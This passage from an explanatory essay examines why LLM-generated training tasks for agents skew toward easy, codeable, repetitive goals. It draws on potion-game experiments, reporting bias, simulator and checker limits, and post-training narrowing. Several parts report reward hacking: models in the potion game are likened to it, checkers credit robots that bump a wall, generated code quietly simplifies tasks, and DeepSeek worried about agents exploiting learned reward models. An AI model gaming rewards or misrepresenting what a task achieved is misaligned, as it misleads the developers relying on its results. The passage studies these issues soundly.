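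Molinaro and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a system exploits an easy way to score well. The comparison may be a little harsh, since the prompt never told the model to learn all the recipes. But nobody told or paid the people to learn them all either, and most of them learned several.

Claude chose two-ingredient potions 62% of the time, almost exactly as often as people did, but the similar averages are misleading because Claude chose for a different reason. In all 50 runs, the potion it chose most often was the first on the list. It kept trying to make that potion even though it nearly always failed, so whether it practiced an easy recipe or a hard one depended largely on the order of the list. In the published example, four of the six potions take two ingredients, so choosing at random would give 67%. On that basis, people leaned slightly toward the harder potions.

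Centaur, by contrast, moved between potions more than people did but learned very little, so trying many goals isn't enough if the player doesn't stay with any of them long enough to learn it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is the exception. It repeated potions and chose easy ones about as often as people did, and it learned almost every recipe. However, it seldom worked through the possible recipes in the order the ingredients appeared on the screen, though people often did, and its runs varied less than people's games did. Its results show that a language model doesn't have to get stuck on one easy goal, so it is unwise to describe how models choose goals without saying which model.

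The researchers then changed the game to find the cause of the differences. The most informative change replaced the potions with "daxes" and the ingredients with "blickets", and gave each one an invented name. In this version, GPT-5 repeated its previous choice 99% of the time, Claude 94% and Qwen 87%. People don't write more about one dax than another, so these habits can't come from a preference for some subjects over others. A version about acrobatic moves gave similar results, although Claude's success rate in the free rounds rose from 7% to 45%.

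Asking the models to reason for up to 100 words before each choice had mixed effects. GPT-5 became even more repetitive. Qwen's entropy rose from 0.20 to 0.73, and its test score doubled to 38%, still far below people's 64%. This is a weak test of reasoning, because many current models think for much longer than 100 words and the main experiment set GPT-5's reasoning effort to the minimum.

The text format doesn't seem to be the cause either. GPT-5.4, set to medium reasoning, played through a web browser as people had. It repeated its previous potion 84% of the time and scored 18% on the test. Unlike GPT-5, it often stuck with potions it was failing to make, though some of those failures may have come from trouble using the website.

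In another game, players filled fishing nets with one kind of seafood and lost their catch if they switched to another. People tend to stay with their first choice longer than they should. GPT-5 stayed even longer, and Claude switched in only 10 of its 40 runs, while Centaur switched too soon. Gemini and Qwen stayed with their first choice about as much as people did. Across both games, the models differed from people in several directions and sometimes behaved similarly to them.

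A task generator, by contrast, has to invent its goals, and it is usually prompted to produce something new, which should discourage the repetition that GPT-5 showed. The potion game is also small, and the models learned only from the record of earlier rounds in their prompts, without any training. Still, the surprise test comes closer than anything in the pastime experiment to measuring the harm from narrow choices, because each model's choices determined which recipes it had a chance to learn.

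### What people do and what they write about

A pretraining prior comes from text, and people don't write about things in proportion to how often they do them. Gordon and Van Durme called this mismatch reporting bias in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013). In about a trillion words of web text from 2006, they found "murdered" 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. The phrase "was late" appeared about 15 times as often as "was on time".

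They suggest two main reasons. People leave out what their readers already know, so nobody writes that a man they met had two legs. People also write about what they expect others to find interesting. The effect on a body of text can be written as a product:

s(t) ∝ f(t) · w(t)

The share of text about an activity, s(t), depends on how often the activity happens, f(t), and how many times people mention it per occurrence, w(t). Transport accidents show how much w(t) can vary. In the United States in 2006, motorcycles crashed 101,474 times and airplanes 83 times, yet the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often, or about 7,300 times per plane crash and fewer than three times per motorcycle crash. These ratios are rough because the text also covers other years and countries, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

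Gordon and Van Durme also argue that people hardly ever write down some knowledge because they learn it by moving around in the world before they can talk. One of their examples is that you can't grab something that is out of reach. A robot would need to practice many skills of this kind, but the text a language model learns from contains relatively little about them.

A model trained on text that mentions murder more often than breathing doesn't necessarily rate murder as more common. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) found that early language models estimated the frequency of common but rarely mentioned actions better than raw word counts did, although they overestimated very rare actions. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested larger models on the typical colors of 521 objects. Word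 counts gave the right color for only 36% of the objects. They were wrong about bananas, for example, because books mention green bananas more often than yellow ones. The largest model, Google's PaLM, was right for 65% of the objects after seeing five examples.

Larger models can often recover what is typical when someone asks them directly, but a prompt to propose tasks is a different kind of request. A model could correctly answer that people do laundry every week and still never propose laundry as a task, just as a novelist knows that characters sleep but seldom describes it. Tests of models' knowledge of ordinary life are therefore weak evidence of what they will propose.

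What people write also depends on the instructions they get. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied the captions used to train models that process both images and text. People are more likely to caption a photo "at the game today!" than to count the people in it. The researchers estimate that about 0.1% of captions in LAION, a huge collection of images from the web, describe where things are relative to each other. Models trained on such captions were poor at spatial questions and counting, and more data of the same kind didn't fix this. With different instructions, people captioning the same images mentioned counts and positions two to three times as often.

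### How much reporting bias explains

The shortage of household and relaxation tasks in GPT-4o's output fits reporting bias well, since people spend a lot of time resting and tidying up but have little reason to write about it. The participants in the pastime experiment were also writing, so the comparison isn't strictly between what people do and what they write. But they were asked what they would do, and that question, like the caption instructions, probably led them to mention ordinary things they would normally leave out.

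Another explanation, from Lu and colleagues, is that training on human preferences rewards answers people find engaging, which would discourage a model from suggesting a nap even if naps were common in its pretraining data. Their experiment can't separate this effect from that of pretraining, because they tested only a model that had gone through both.

Reporting bias explains the shortage of social tasks much less convincingly, because people often write about each other. In the 2006 web text, "spoke" appeared 11.6 million times and "laughed" 3.9 million, both well ahead of "murdered". If GPT-4o simply proposed what people write about, many of its tasks should involve other people. It may design activities for one person because a chat model usually answers one person at a time, but nobody has tested this.

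The prediction for physical effort could go either way, because text leaves out a lot of basic movement but newspapers devote whole sections to sports. Lu and colleagues attribute the gap to GPT-4o's lack of a body, since people know from experience what they can do with a pillow or a hanger. This explanation is plausible, and it overlaps with reporting bias, because a model could learn the same things from text if people wrote them down.

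The version of the potion game with invented words shows that reporting bias doesn't explain the repetition. A generator could therefore favor some subjects over others and, separately, keep returning to an easy, familiar or first-listed option whatever the subject. Adding more text about housework to the training data might help with the choice of subjects but wouldn't stop the repetition.

Records of real behavior give mixed support to the broader idea that models neglect the mundane. In one set, from the Chinese video and shopping platform Kuaishou, users mostly do nothing in response to what they see, and take a positive action, such as liking a video, less than 10% of the time. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) reports that models predicting these users' actions overestimated their engagement by 40–60%. This is consistent with reporting bias, because people rarely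 write about the videos they scrolled past, but training models to be agreeable could produce the same error.

In *Empirical Grounding Improves the Realism of LLM Agents Simulating Human Behavior* (2026), agents without data on how people spend their time devoted much of the simulated day to biological needs and almost none to work. If reporting bias were the main influence, biological needs should have been among the first activities the agents left out.

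Qi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *XChoice*, found no consistent direction of bias. They gave five models the characteristics of 4,307 Americans from a national time-use survey and asked how each person would divide up a day. They estimated how factors such as age and earnings affected the answers, and compared these effects with those in the survey. Claude 3.7's estimates were closest to the survey's, while Qwen 2.5's tended to run in the opposite direction for work, leisure and sleep. Whether a model underrepresents an ordinary activity seems to depend on the model and the question, so it has to be measured each time.

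### Telling the model whom to imitate

In the pastime experiment, describing a person to the model and asking what that person would do made little difference. Adding a participant's profile raised the share of household tasks from 3% to 5% and lowered the share of multiplayer tasks from 29% to 24%, further from the 58% among people's tasks. People who valued openness to change invented tasks that raters found more novel and more fun. Lu and colleagues report that the model didn't reproduce such patterns when given the same information.

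Molinaro and colleagues told three models to act like a university student taking part in a study for course credit, which described many of their human players. GPT-5's entropy fell from 0.12 to 0.08, and Qwen's stayed at 0.20. Gemini changed more, but became less like the human players. It had repeated potions about as often as people did, but with the new instruction it did so only 33% of the time. It also went through all six potions in a fixed order about ten times per game, compared with twice for people. Gemini may have been imitating a diligent student, though most of the students didn't play that way.

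Even descriptions that people write about themselves may not help. For *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (2026), Cheng, Yang and colleagues filmed a shared office for 43 hours and built simulated versions of its five regular occupants. They sorted what everyone did into six activities, such as using a computer, having a meal or taking a break. They then compared the real and simulated days using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the shares of time spent on each activity are identical and grows as the shares become more different.

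When the model was given only a person's name and pronouns, the simulated workers had a divergence of 0.21. The divergence was 0.24 with descriptions the workers wrote themselves, 0.19 with descriptions based on the recordings, and 0.22 with two of the person's actual days. With only five people, these differences are too small to conclude that any of the methods much improved how the simulated workers divided their time.

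The divergence fell to 0.010 when the program chose activities using frequencies measured from the recordings. This was expected, since the researchers compared the results with the same recordings, but it suggests that the descriptions lacked the right kind of information. A profile can describe someone as sociable and fond of routine without including how many minutes a day that person spends on the phone. Self-descriptions may also be biased, because people asked to describe their workday are likely to leave out the dull parts.

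With population data, simulations can reproduce the human mix of activities even on a large scale. In *CityReal* (2026), 3,000 simulated residents of the Tokyo area closely matched Japan's national time-use survey in how much of the day each age group spent on work, commuting, housework, and sleep and personal care. The system includes a step that aligns the agents with human data, so the match doesn't show what the model would have done by itself. Correct totals can also hide other errors. In the office simulation, the workers simulated from measured frequencies switched activities more than twice as often as the real ones, and their days were far more alike.

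## Why tasks that are easy to write as code win out

Suppose a generator proposed exactly the mix of tasks that people set themselves. An agent could still end up practicing a different mix, because every proposal has to become a working program, and some kinds of task survive that step far more often than others. The formula for training shares represents the step with a single factor, b(t), which combines three separate requirements:

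b(t) = r(t) · w(t) · v(t)

The factor r(t) is 1 if the simulator can represent task t and 0 if it can't. The factor w(t) is the chance that the model then writes a working environment, and v(t) is the chance that it also writes code that detects success. A model that programs better would raise w(t), but it couldn't simulate water in a simulator that can't model it, or measure a goal that nobody knows how to measure.

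### What the simulator can represent

Faldor and colleagues had OMNI-EPIC write every environment for PyBullet, a simulator used mainly for rigid objects. They also prompted the model to suggest only tasks that a robot could complete in PyBullet, so the simulator affects what the model proposes as well as what it can build. A model that follows this instruction probably won't suggest kneading dough, even if its pretraining data included many bread recipes.

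The objects available in a simulator matter as much as its physics. In *RoboGen*, Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 propose household tasks for a robot arm, choose objects from large libraries of 3D models, and write the rewards. They checked 155 of these tasks by hand and found 19 that didn't work. In nine of those, an object lacked a moving part that the task needed. For example, the kettle's lid could tilt but not come off, so the robot couldn't fill the kettle with water. The same problem ruled out making coffee, filling a dispenser and stirring a pot. The robot could still open the kettle's lid, and it learned to do so in 75% of runs. An agent trained on the working tasks would therefore practice opening kettles but not filling them.

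Researchers sometimes restrict the objects to make the coding easier. For *GenSim2*, Hua, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a library that includes objects with hinges or sliding parts, and kept only one movable joint in each to make them easier for the language model to interpret. The ovens have a door that opens but no knobs that turn, so GenSim2 could not generate RoboGen's tasks of setting an oven's temperature, timer or cooking function. The library's other objects are rigid, which also rules out tasks with cloth, rope or dough, whatever the model proposed.

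In a system with a fixed simulator and a fixed set of objects, r(t) is 0 for many ordinary activities, and a better prompt for the generator cannot change that. A simulator learned from video might loosen these limits.

### Writing the environment without errors

If five attempts to repair a task's code fail, OMNI-EPIC drops the task and generates another, which may be simpler. The archive includes tasks that an agent tried and failed to learn, but not tasks dropped at this point, so later prompts contain no record of them.

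Retries reduce the relative advantage of easy tasks over hard ones, at least when the errors are careless. Suppose, with invented figures, that each independent attempt works 50% of the time on a simple task and 10% of the time on a complicated one. The simple task is five times as likely to work on the first attempt, but only 2.4 times as likely to work within five attempts (97% versus 41%). If the model misunderstands the task, it will probably fail in the same way each time, and retries won't help much.

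A repair loop that relies on error messages also misses programs that run but do the wrong thing. Some of RoboGen's failures were of this kind. GPT-4 didn't know which hinge angle meant open and which meant closed, so it wrote a reward for folding a chair that encouraged the robot to unfold it. In another task, a window the robot was supposed to open halfway was already open at the start.

Other programs turn a difficult task into an easier one. In one OMNI-EPIC task, the robot has to clean up a construction site by picking up bricks, scrap metal and planks and carrying each piece to the right bin. (The prompt had told the model not to suggest tasks that involve picking things up.) The program gives the robot no way to carry anything. A piece counts as picked up once the robot touches it, and as sorted once the piece touches the correct bin. The bins are solid blocks, so nothing can go inside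 them. The task description includes an excavator with a swinging arm, but in the program it is a ball that moves in a circle. An agent trained in this environment would practice pushing blocks against other blocks.

This example comes from the long run in which no agents trained, so it shows only what the model wrote. But it suggests how the range of tasks could shrink without any task being dropped. The description still includes the words "construction site", and anyone counting tasks by their descriptions would record a cleaning task.

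GenSim2 is one of the few papers to measure how coding success depends on how the task was invented. Hua and colleagues used two methods to generate tasks with several steps, such as opening a box, putting a ball inside and closing it. One method combined simple tasks already in a library. The other had the model invent the whole task and then write each step from scratch.

| How GPT-4 made the long task | Ran without errors | Solved |
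|---|---|---|
| Combined existing tasks | 100% | 68% |
| Invented a new task and divided it into steps | 83% | 54% |

With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, the second method improved to 87% and 60%. The difference makes sense because code that already works is less likely to crash than new code. A system that discards failed programs will therefore keep a larger share of its recombinations than of its inventions. If it started with equal numbers of both and kept only the tasks it could solve, recombinations would make up 56% of the tasks it kept. This shift is modest, but it repeats each time the system adds those tasks to its library and draws on them again.

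### Checking success with code

A program can easily check anything the simulator stores as a number. In an OMNI-EPIC task about knocking over a tower, the robot succeeds once the highest block is no more than one block's height above the lowest. Other checkers test whether the robot is close enough to a target or whether two objects are touching.

Many goals can't be defined by positions and contacts alone. Faldor and colleagues give as examples building a castle and arranging boxes to resemble an elephant. The simulator tracks where every box is, but it has no variable for looking like an elephant. A person could tell at a glance, so the researchers tried vision-language models, which process both images and text. They gave the models snapshots of the robot taken every second, along with the task description and code. In early tests in 2024, the models weren't accurate enough, so the researchers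 went back to checkers written as code. They expected better models to solve the problem eventually.

Code that checks only positions and contacts can also accept the wrong behavior. In another OMNI-EPIC task, the robot should push a box against a wall, climb onto the box and jump from it to the top of the wall. The checker tests only whether the robot is touching the wall. A robot that drove around the box and bumped into the wall would pass and receive the same reward bonus as one that made the jump. If an agent learned this shortcut, the archive would list climbing as a mastered skill.

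Motions that repeat over time are difficult for a related reason. Wang, Xian and colleagues found it hard to get correct rewards for knocking on a door or moving the hands back and forth while washing them. A reward based on the hand's position at a single moment can detect whether it is touching the door, but can't distinguish knocking from leaning. The researchers had a person watch videos of the robot to find out which skills it had learned. This avoids the limits of code, but nobody can watch millions of attempts, and the RoboGen paper lists large-scale checking as an unsolved problem.

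### Colored blocks, rope and piles

GenSim, the forerunner of GenSim2, is the clearest published case of a generator favoring tasks that are easy to program, though it is less clear that their ease of programming was the reason.

*GenSim* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) started with a library of ten tasks that people had written for a tabletop robot arm. Given examples from this library, GPT-4 proposed a new task and wrote the code for it. The code also had to produce demonstrations of the solution, because the robot learned by imitation rather than trial and error. GPT-4 then judged three times whether the task should join the library, and the system added it only if all three answers agreed. The library grew to more than 100 tasks, nearly all of which involve picking something up from above and putting it down elsewhere.

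Wang, Ling and colleagues report that "color-coordinated" tasks were common, while tasks with rope or piles of small objects were rarer. Counting the tasks also overstates their variety. GPT-4 proposed "color-sequenced-block-insertion", "put-block-in-bowl" and "color-coordinated-ball-insertion-in-bowls" as separate tasks, but all three have the robot put colored objects into colored bowls.

Wang, Ling and colleagues attribute the loss of rope tasks to the growing library rather than to the difficulty of programming rope. Once most of the examples are about colored blocks, the model proposes more block tasks, especially if the filter that rejects repetitive tasks is off. Rope is still harder to program than blocks. A block has one position and one orientation, whereas a rope can bend anywhere along its length, so both the environment and the checker are more complicated.

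The prompt could also be responsible. It includes the instruction "Tasks that have more colors and shapes are interesting." A model that follows this instruction will propose sorting blocks by color regardless of its pretraining data, its library or how hard the code is to write. No experiment tested the prompt without this sentence.

The researchers narrowed the range further by leaving out tasks they considered too complicated, such as stacking boxes on a pallet, to raise success rates. They also say they focused on picking and placing mainly because their real robot had only a suction cup. Both decisions favored easy tasks, but people made them, so they aren't evidence about GPT-4.

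A task can be hard to learn even when its code works. Robots trained on a single GenSim task succeeded 76% of the time on average, but the rate was only 31% for a task with two ropes and 28% for moving piles along a line. GPT-4 had already written working code for both tasks, and the simulator could represent them, so the low success rates aren't evidence that they were hard to code. To find out whether code difficulty caused the shortage, researchers would need to record every proposal and compare how often rope code and block code fail. The published pass rates don't allow this comparison because they combine all kinds of task.

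### What RoboGen did differently

RoboGen's tasks are more varied than GenSim's, although GPT-4 proposed both. Wang, Xian and colleagues measured the average similarity between embeddings of the task descriptions, which was 0.165 for RoboGen and 0.288 for GenSim (lower means more varied). The gap was larger for pictures of the scenes, at 0.193 for RoboGen and 0.717 for GenSim. The researchers attribute part of the difference to GenSim's restriction to tabletop tasks with a small set of objects. The two systems differ in many other ways, including their prompts, but the comparison shows that GPT-4's own biases don't limit it to proposing tasks with colored blocks.

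RoboGen also trained robots to handle soft materials, with tasks such as flattening dough, bending a noodle into a U and placing filling on a dumpling wrapper. GPT-4 described the target shape in words, and image and shape generators turned the description into a three-dimensional model. GPT-4 didn't have to write a reward for any of these tasks because the reward was always the earth mover's distance, which measures how far material has to move to change the current shape into the target. Cutting dough in half and rolling it out succeeded in every run.

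This is good evidence that the difficulty of a kind of task depends partly on the tools people have prepared. A rope can't be described simply by one position, but a general measure of shape would make many rope tasks as easy to reward as block tasks. This measure has its own bias, though, because it works only for goals that are shapes. The prompt for soft materials excludes boiling, frying and other chemical changes, and includes a request for tasks related to baked foods, which explains why so many of the tasks involve dough.

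RoboGen's prompt for household objects rules out assembling, disassembling and cleaning them. It also gives GPT-4 a list of the object's joints and asks for tasks that use those joints. Unsurprisingly, about 30% of the task names in the published list contain "open" or "close". A household robot also needs to clean things, but RoboGen excluded cleaning before GPT-4 proposed any tasks.

### How the differences multiply

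The mix of tasks can shift substantially between proposal and training. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30% of the tasks a model proposes involve blocks and 5% involve rope. The model writes a working environment for 90% of the block tasks and 30% of the rope tasks. It then writes a correct checker for 90% of the remaining block tasks and 40% of the remaining rope tasks.

| Stage | Block tasks, share of all proposals | Rope tasks, share of all proposals | Ratio |
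|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 30% | 5% | 6 to 1 |
| Environment works | 27% | 1.5% | 18 to 1 |
| Checker works too | 24.3% | 0.6% | 40.5 to 1 |

Out of 1,000 proposals, the agent would receive 243 block tasks and 6 rope tasks. Someone who saw only those 249 tasks might conclude that the model rarely proposes rope tasks, although it proposed 50 and 44 of them failed before reaching the agent.

Even if the generator proposed block and rope tasks equally often, the agent would still get 6.75 times as many block tasks because of the difference in coding and checking. In this example, that difference contributes slightly more to the final ratio than the difference in proposals does.

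Better programming would only partly reduce the imbalance. If the model wrote working environments equally often for both kinds of task, the ratio would fall from 40.5 to 13.5, but the gap in checking would remain until someone found a better way to recognize success. The ratio has probably fallen in real systems, since current models write code much more reliably than GPT-4 did in 2023. Nobody has repeated the GenSim or RoboGen measurements with a current model, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

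The example also assumes that the system does nothing about failures except drop them. A developer who wanted 100 rope tasks could set a quota and keep generating, which at these rates would take about 17,000 proposals from the same generator, or about 830 if the prompt asked only for rope tasks. But someone would first have to notice that rope tasks were missing.

### Programming habits

Strong preferences about how to program could affect which tasks models can build. *LLMs Love Python* (Twist, Zhang et al., 2025) tested eight language models on coding problems that left the choice of programming language open. The models chose Python for 90–97% of standard benchmark problems. When asked for the first files of new projects for which Python was a poor choice, they still used it 58% of the time. In 83% of the projects, they used a different language from the one they had recommended.

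The last result is the most relevant to task generation, because a model may be able to identify a better option and still choose the familiar one when it starts to write. Similarly, a model that can state that an excavator has an arm could still write code for a ball because balls are easy to create. The comparison is only suggestive, because OMNI-EPIC's prompt included sample programs with ready-made functions for boxes and spheres, and the model may have copied those.

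A preference for Python doesn't by itself imply a preference for particular tasks. Python can describe a rope just as well as it can describe a block. OMNI-EPIC specified the language, so the model's language preferences had no effect there. Using Python may be sensible if a model makes fewer mistakes in it.

The preference matters more directly when the agent is learning to program. A generator free to choose the language for each exercise would probably use Python far more often than a typical company does. This is an inference from the study, which measured how models write code, not which exercises they set.

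### Cheap checks for language-model agents

When the agent is a language model, the simulator is usually an ordinary computer, and current models can write most of the software an exercise needs. Checking is therefore the most important of the three requirements, and the effort it takes varies enormously between subjects.

A program can check an agent's final answer in mathematics against a known one, or run the agent's code against tests. DeepSeek (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used these two kinds of check to train an early reasoning model. It avoided scoring answers with a neural network at that stage because the model could learn to exploit the network's mistakes, and retraining the network would take more computing. Later in training, it used learned reward models for general helpfulness, where no simple rule was available.

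Programming also has the advantage that many of the checks already exist, because software projects often come with tests that programmers wrote for their own purposes. GLM-5's developers relied on such tests when they turned real software issues into environments. Eulogies and difficult conversations with colleagues don't come with tests, so a developer who wants an agent to practice these has to pay someone to judge each attempt or trust a model to do it.

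Developers have a reason to choose coding and math even if they consider other skills equally important, because each attempt costs less to judge and a fixed budget buys more practice. The same thing happens within programming. Tests can show that a bug is gone, but they rarely measure whether the next programmer will understand the fix, so an agent gets plenty of practice at fixing bugs but little at making its fixes easy to understand.

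One explanation for the amount of coding practice is that code is easy to check. Another is that companies pay a lot for agents that can program, so a developer might choose the same tasks even if every subject were equally easy to check. Published descriptions of training don't distinguish between the two motives.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. We would expect this gap if agents practiced mostly on tasks that are easy to check. But it could also arise if open-ended tasks were harder to learn from the same amount of practice, so we can't infer from the gap how much practice each kind received.

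The main counterexample to the argument is grading by language models. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues (2025) trained a model on medical and science questions, each with its own list of criteria for grading answers. A criterion might require the answer to mention a particular warning sign. A language model checked each answer against the criteria and the results became the reward, so training didn't require a program that could recognize good medical advice. The trained model did better on health questions than one whose grader gave each answer a single overall score.

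Models can also grade agents in virtual worlds. SIMA 2 learns from Gemini's scores, which is close to what Faldor and colleagues hoped in 2024 to do with vision-language models. Agents can now practice goals that don't correspond to a number in the simulator's memory.

So tasks no longer need code-based checks to be used for training, but they still seem more likely to reach an agent when checking the results is reliable and takes little compute. Running a test takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time. A model grader uses more compute per attempt, and its mistakes can train the agent to do the wrong thing. In subjects where experts themselves disagree, a model grader may be hardly better than guessing, as in Baig and colleagues' test with research proposals. An agent that learned to plan research from such grades would receive a very noisy reward.

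Grading by criteria can also introduce new preferences, often those of another language model that chooses the criteria. An agent that writes condolence letters might then practice including every element on the list, because a model can easily check for each one. The letter's tone matters more to the reader but would have little effect on the reward.

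## Telling pretraining apart from later training, prompts and examples

Failed code and weak checkers explain only part of an uneven training mix, because a generator's proposals are already uneven before anyone runs them. Suppose a generator keeps proposing ball games. Its pretraining text may mention them often. Post-training may have favored lively answers, which would favor ball games over chores like mopping a floor. The instructions may ask for something fun to watch, or the examples in the prompt may include a ball.

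Pretraining text, later training, the prompt and the examples could each produce the same list of tasks. Only the effect of pretraining text is a pretraining prior in the strict sense, so calling every observed preference a pretraining prior assumes a cause that nobody has checked. The distinction matters in practice because anyone can rewrite a prompt in minutes, while very few people can change a leading model's pretraining data.

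### Why a list of proposals can't reveal its cause

Developers often post-train a model by rewarding answers that people prefer, while penalizing the model for drifting too far from where it started. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, set out what this training produces in the ideal case. Applied to task proposals, with the same prompt before and after, their formula becomes:

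p_after(t) = p_before(t) · exp(β R(t)) / Z

Here p_before(t) is the model's chance of proposing task t before this training, and R(t) is the reward for proposing it. β sets how much the reward counts relative to the penalty, and Z rescales the chances so they add up to one.

In this idealized picture, post-training reweights the earlier tendencies rather than replacing them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model proposed ball games twice as often as laundry before post-training, and that βR is 1.5 higher for ball games. Since exp(1.5) is about 4.5, the trained model proposes ball games about nine times as often as laundry. A model that started with a ratio of nine to one and received equal rewards for both would end up with the same ratio. Someone who sees only the final proposals can't tell the two cases apart.

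### What models write about when nobody suggests a topic

Researchers can reduce the influence of instructions and examples by removing nearly all of them. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave 16 models 36 short openings that name no subject, such as "Actually," and "Let's break this down." They collected 16,000 continuations from each model and had a language model label the topics.

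The four model families wrote about noticeably different things. Programming made up 27.1% of the output from OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, and mathematics 24.6%. The two subjects together made up 22.7% of Qwen's output, 19.9% of DeepSeek's and a smaller share of Llama's. Llama leaned toward literature (9.1%), psychology and philosophy, while Qwen often wrote multiple-choice exam questions. Religion made up 4.6% of DeepSeek's output and almost none of GPT-OSS's.

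GPT-OSS had also labeled the texts by topic, so Kwon and Zou had a Gemini model and a Claude model relabel about an eighth of them. All three models chose the same topic for only 63% of this sample, but programming and math made up more than half of GPT-OSS's output by each model's labels.

These results suggest that models don't simply reflect how often people write about things. All four families presumably learned from much of the same public web text, yet their most frequent topics differ. Their developers may have chosen different pretraining text, for example by adding extra code, or post-trained the models differently. Kwon and Zou suspect that Qwen trained on a lot of exam questions, but the experiment can't show at which stage. All 16 models had been post-trained, so there was no base model (a model straight out of pretraining) to compare them with.

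GPT-OSS's preference may be connected to the popularity of code and math as training tasks. A model whose later training consisted mostly of problems with checkable answers might propose more of them, and a task generator built on that model would pass the preference to the next agent. This is a guess, and testing it would require versions of the model from before and after that training.

Even these minimal prompts affected the topics. Openings like "This article presents" led to more medicine and biology, while conversational openings and bare punctuation led to more math and programming. Switching between two halves of the prompt set changed GPT-OSS's mix of topics about as much as switching between its small and large models (Jensen–Shannon divergences of roughly 0.08 and 0.06, respectively).

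Kwon and Zou also left out the chat template, the hidden markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. With the template, the models often answered an opening by asking what the user wanted. In a separate test, 14 models wrote metaphors about time. Most of the metaphors were about rivers or weavers with the template, but without it the models also compared time to mirrors, architects and currencies. A task generator normally runs with a chat template, so Kwon and Zou's percentages are a poor forecast of what it would propose.

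They are also a poor guide to what a model can do. GPT-OSS wrote about law less than 0.2% of the time, but Kwon and Zou point out that it doesn't necessarily do worse than the other models on legal tests. Similarly, a generator that never suggests a bargaining task might write a good one when asked.

### Before and after post-training

Some developers release both a base model and its post-trained version. The two share the same pretraining, so any difference between them must come from what happened afterwards. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) gave both versions of a model eight prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled 50 answers to each prompt from each version. For every prompt, the post-trained version gave its most common answer more often than the base model gave its own, and it named fewer different things.

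The same narrowing shows up in longer texts. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compares stories beginning "Once upon a time" from pairs of base and post-trained models. The post-trained models' stories were much less varied, and larger post-trained models generally varied less than smaller ones. Their stories were still less varied than the base models' when they brainstormed first or wrote several different stories in one response. Many task generators rely on these techniques for variety.

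How much variety disappears depends on the training data as well as the method. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows the open Olmo 3 models through three separate lines of post-training. The same method reduced variety by different amounts depending on the earlier training data. Preventing the reasoning models from writing out their reasoning didn't restore any variety, so the loss seems to be in the models' weights rather than caused by writing out the reasoning.

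This is strong evidence that post-training makes proposals narrower, but much weaker evidence about which proposals become most common. Suppose a base model suggests ball games 30% of the time, more than anything else. If its post-trained version suggests them 80% of the time, post-training has amplified a preference from pretraining. If it suggests puzzles 80% of the time instead, post-training has created a new preference. A measure of variety gives the same result in both cases.

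Some generators use only the model's most probable answer. OMNI-EPIC, for example, runs at temperature 0, so it would give one answer per prompt even if the probabilities were widely spread. Some narrowness may also be unrelated to subject matter, since GPT-5 kept repeating its choices in the potion game even when everything had an invented name.

### Swapping the post-training data

A before-and-after comparison can also make a difference seem to come from post-training when it was already latent in the base model. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) reports a clear case from a study of cognitive biases, or systematic errors of judgment. The study measured, among other things, belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true. Scores run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no bias.

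The base models OLMo and T5 scored nearly the same, at 0.04 and −0.03. After instruction tuning (training on examples of instructions and good responses) on different datasets, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. This suggests that the two datasets moved their scores in opposite directions.

To test this, Itzhak and colleagues used a method they called cross-tuning. They trained each base model on each dataset, with three random seeds per combination. If the data had caused the difference, the biases should have changed with the dataset. Instead, most models built on OLMo stayed negative and most built on T5 stayed positive. The base models apparently differed in a way that became visible only once they learned to follow instructions.

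The pattern was similar but weaker across all 32 biases in the study. The researchers measured how clearly the models formed groups, using the silhouette score, which is 1 for tight, well-separated groups and around 0 when there is no grouping. Grouping by base model scored 0.10, and grouping by instruction data scored 0.03. Both scores are low, so the two factors leave much of the variation unexplained. Still, an algorithm that sorted the models without information about their origins separated them by base model with two exceptions. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained.

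OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, so the experiment doesn't show that their pretraining text caused the difference. The only post-training was instruction tuning, which adjusted a small set of added weights. Heavy reinforcement learning could override more of what a base model learned.

Christian and colleagues found a similar persistence in reward models, which score a model's answers during post-training. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model and train it on pairs of answers, each labeled with the answer people preferred. Among one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while one built on Llama scored "Freedom" highest. The same developer had trained both on the same human preferences.

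Among ten leading reward models, those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and ability, and those built on Gemma to words about relationships. The pretrained models' word probabilities showed the same split. When the researchers trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to largely remove it. A gap between Qwen and the other two remained even after 100,000.

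Pretraining can affect both R(t) and p_before(t), so the two factors aren't independent. A company that builds its reward model from its own language model might reward some of the tendencies the language model already had. An interestingness judge also starts from a pretrained model and could inherit preferences from it.

These studies cover favorite foods, stories, errors of judgment and one-word answers about values, but not task proposals for agents. Together they make it plausible that base models have a lasting effect on which tasks a generator prefers, and that post-training makes the preference stronger and narrower. But a preference between tasks, such as parkour over laundry, might be easier or harder to change than a preference between values, such as freedom over love.

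### How examples steer the output

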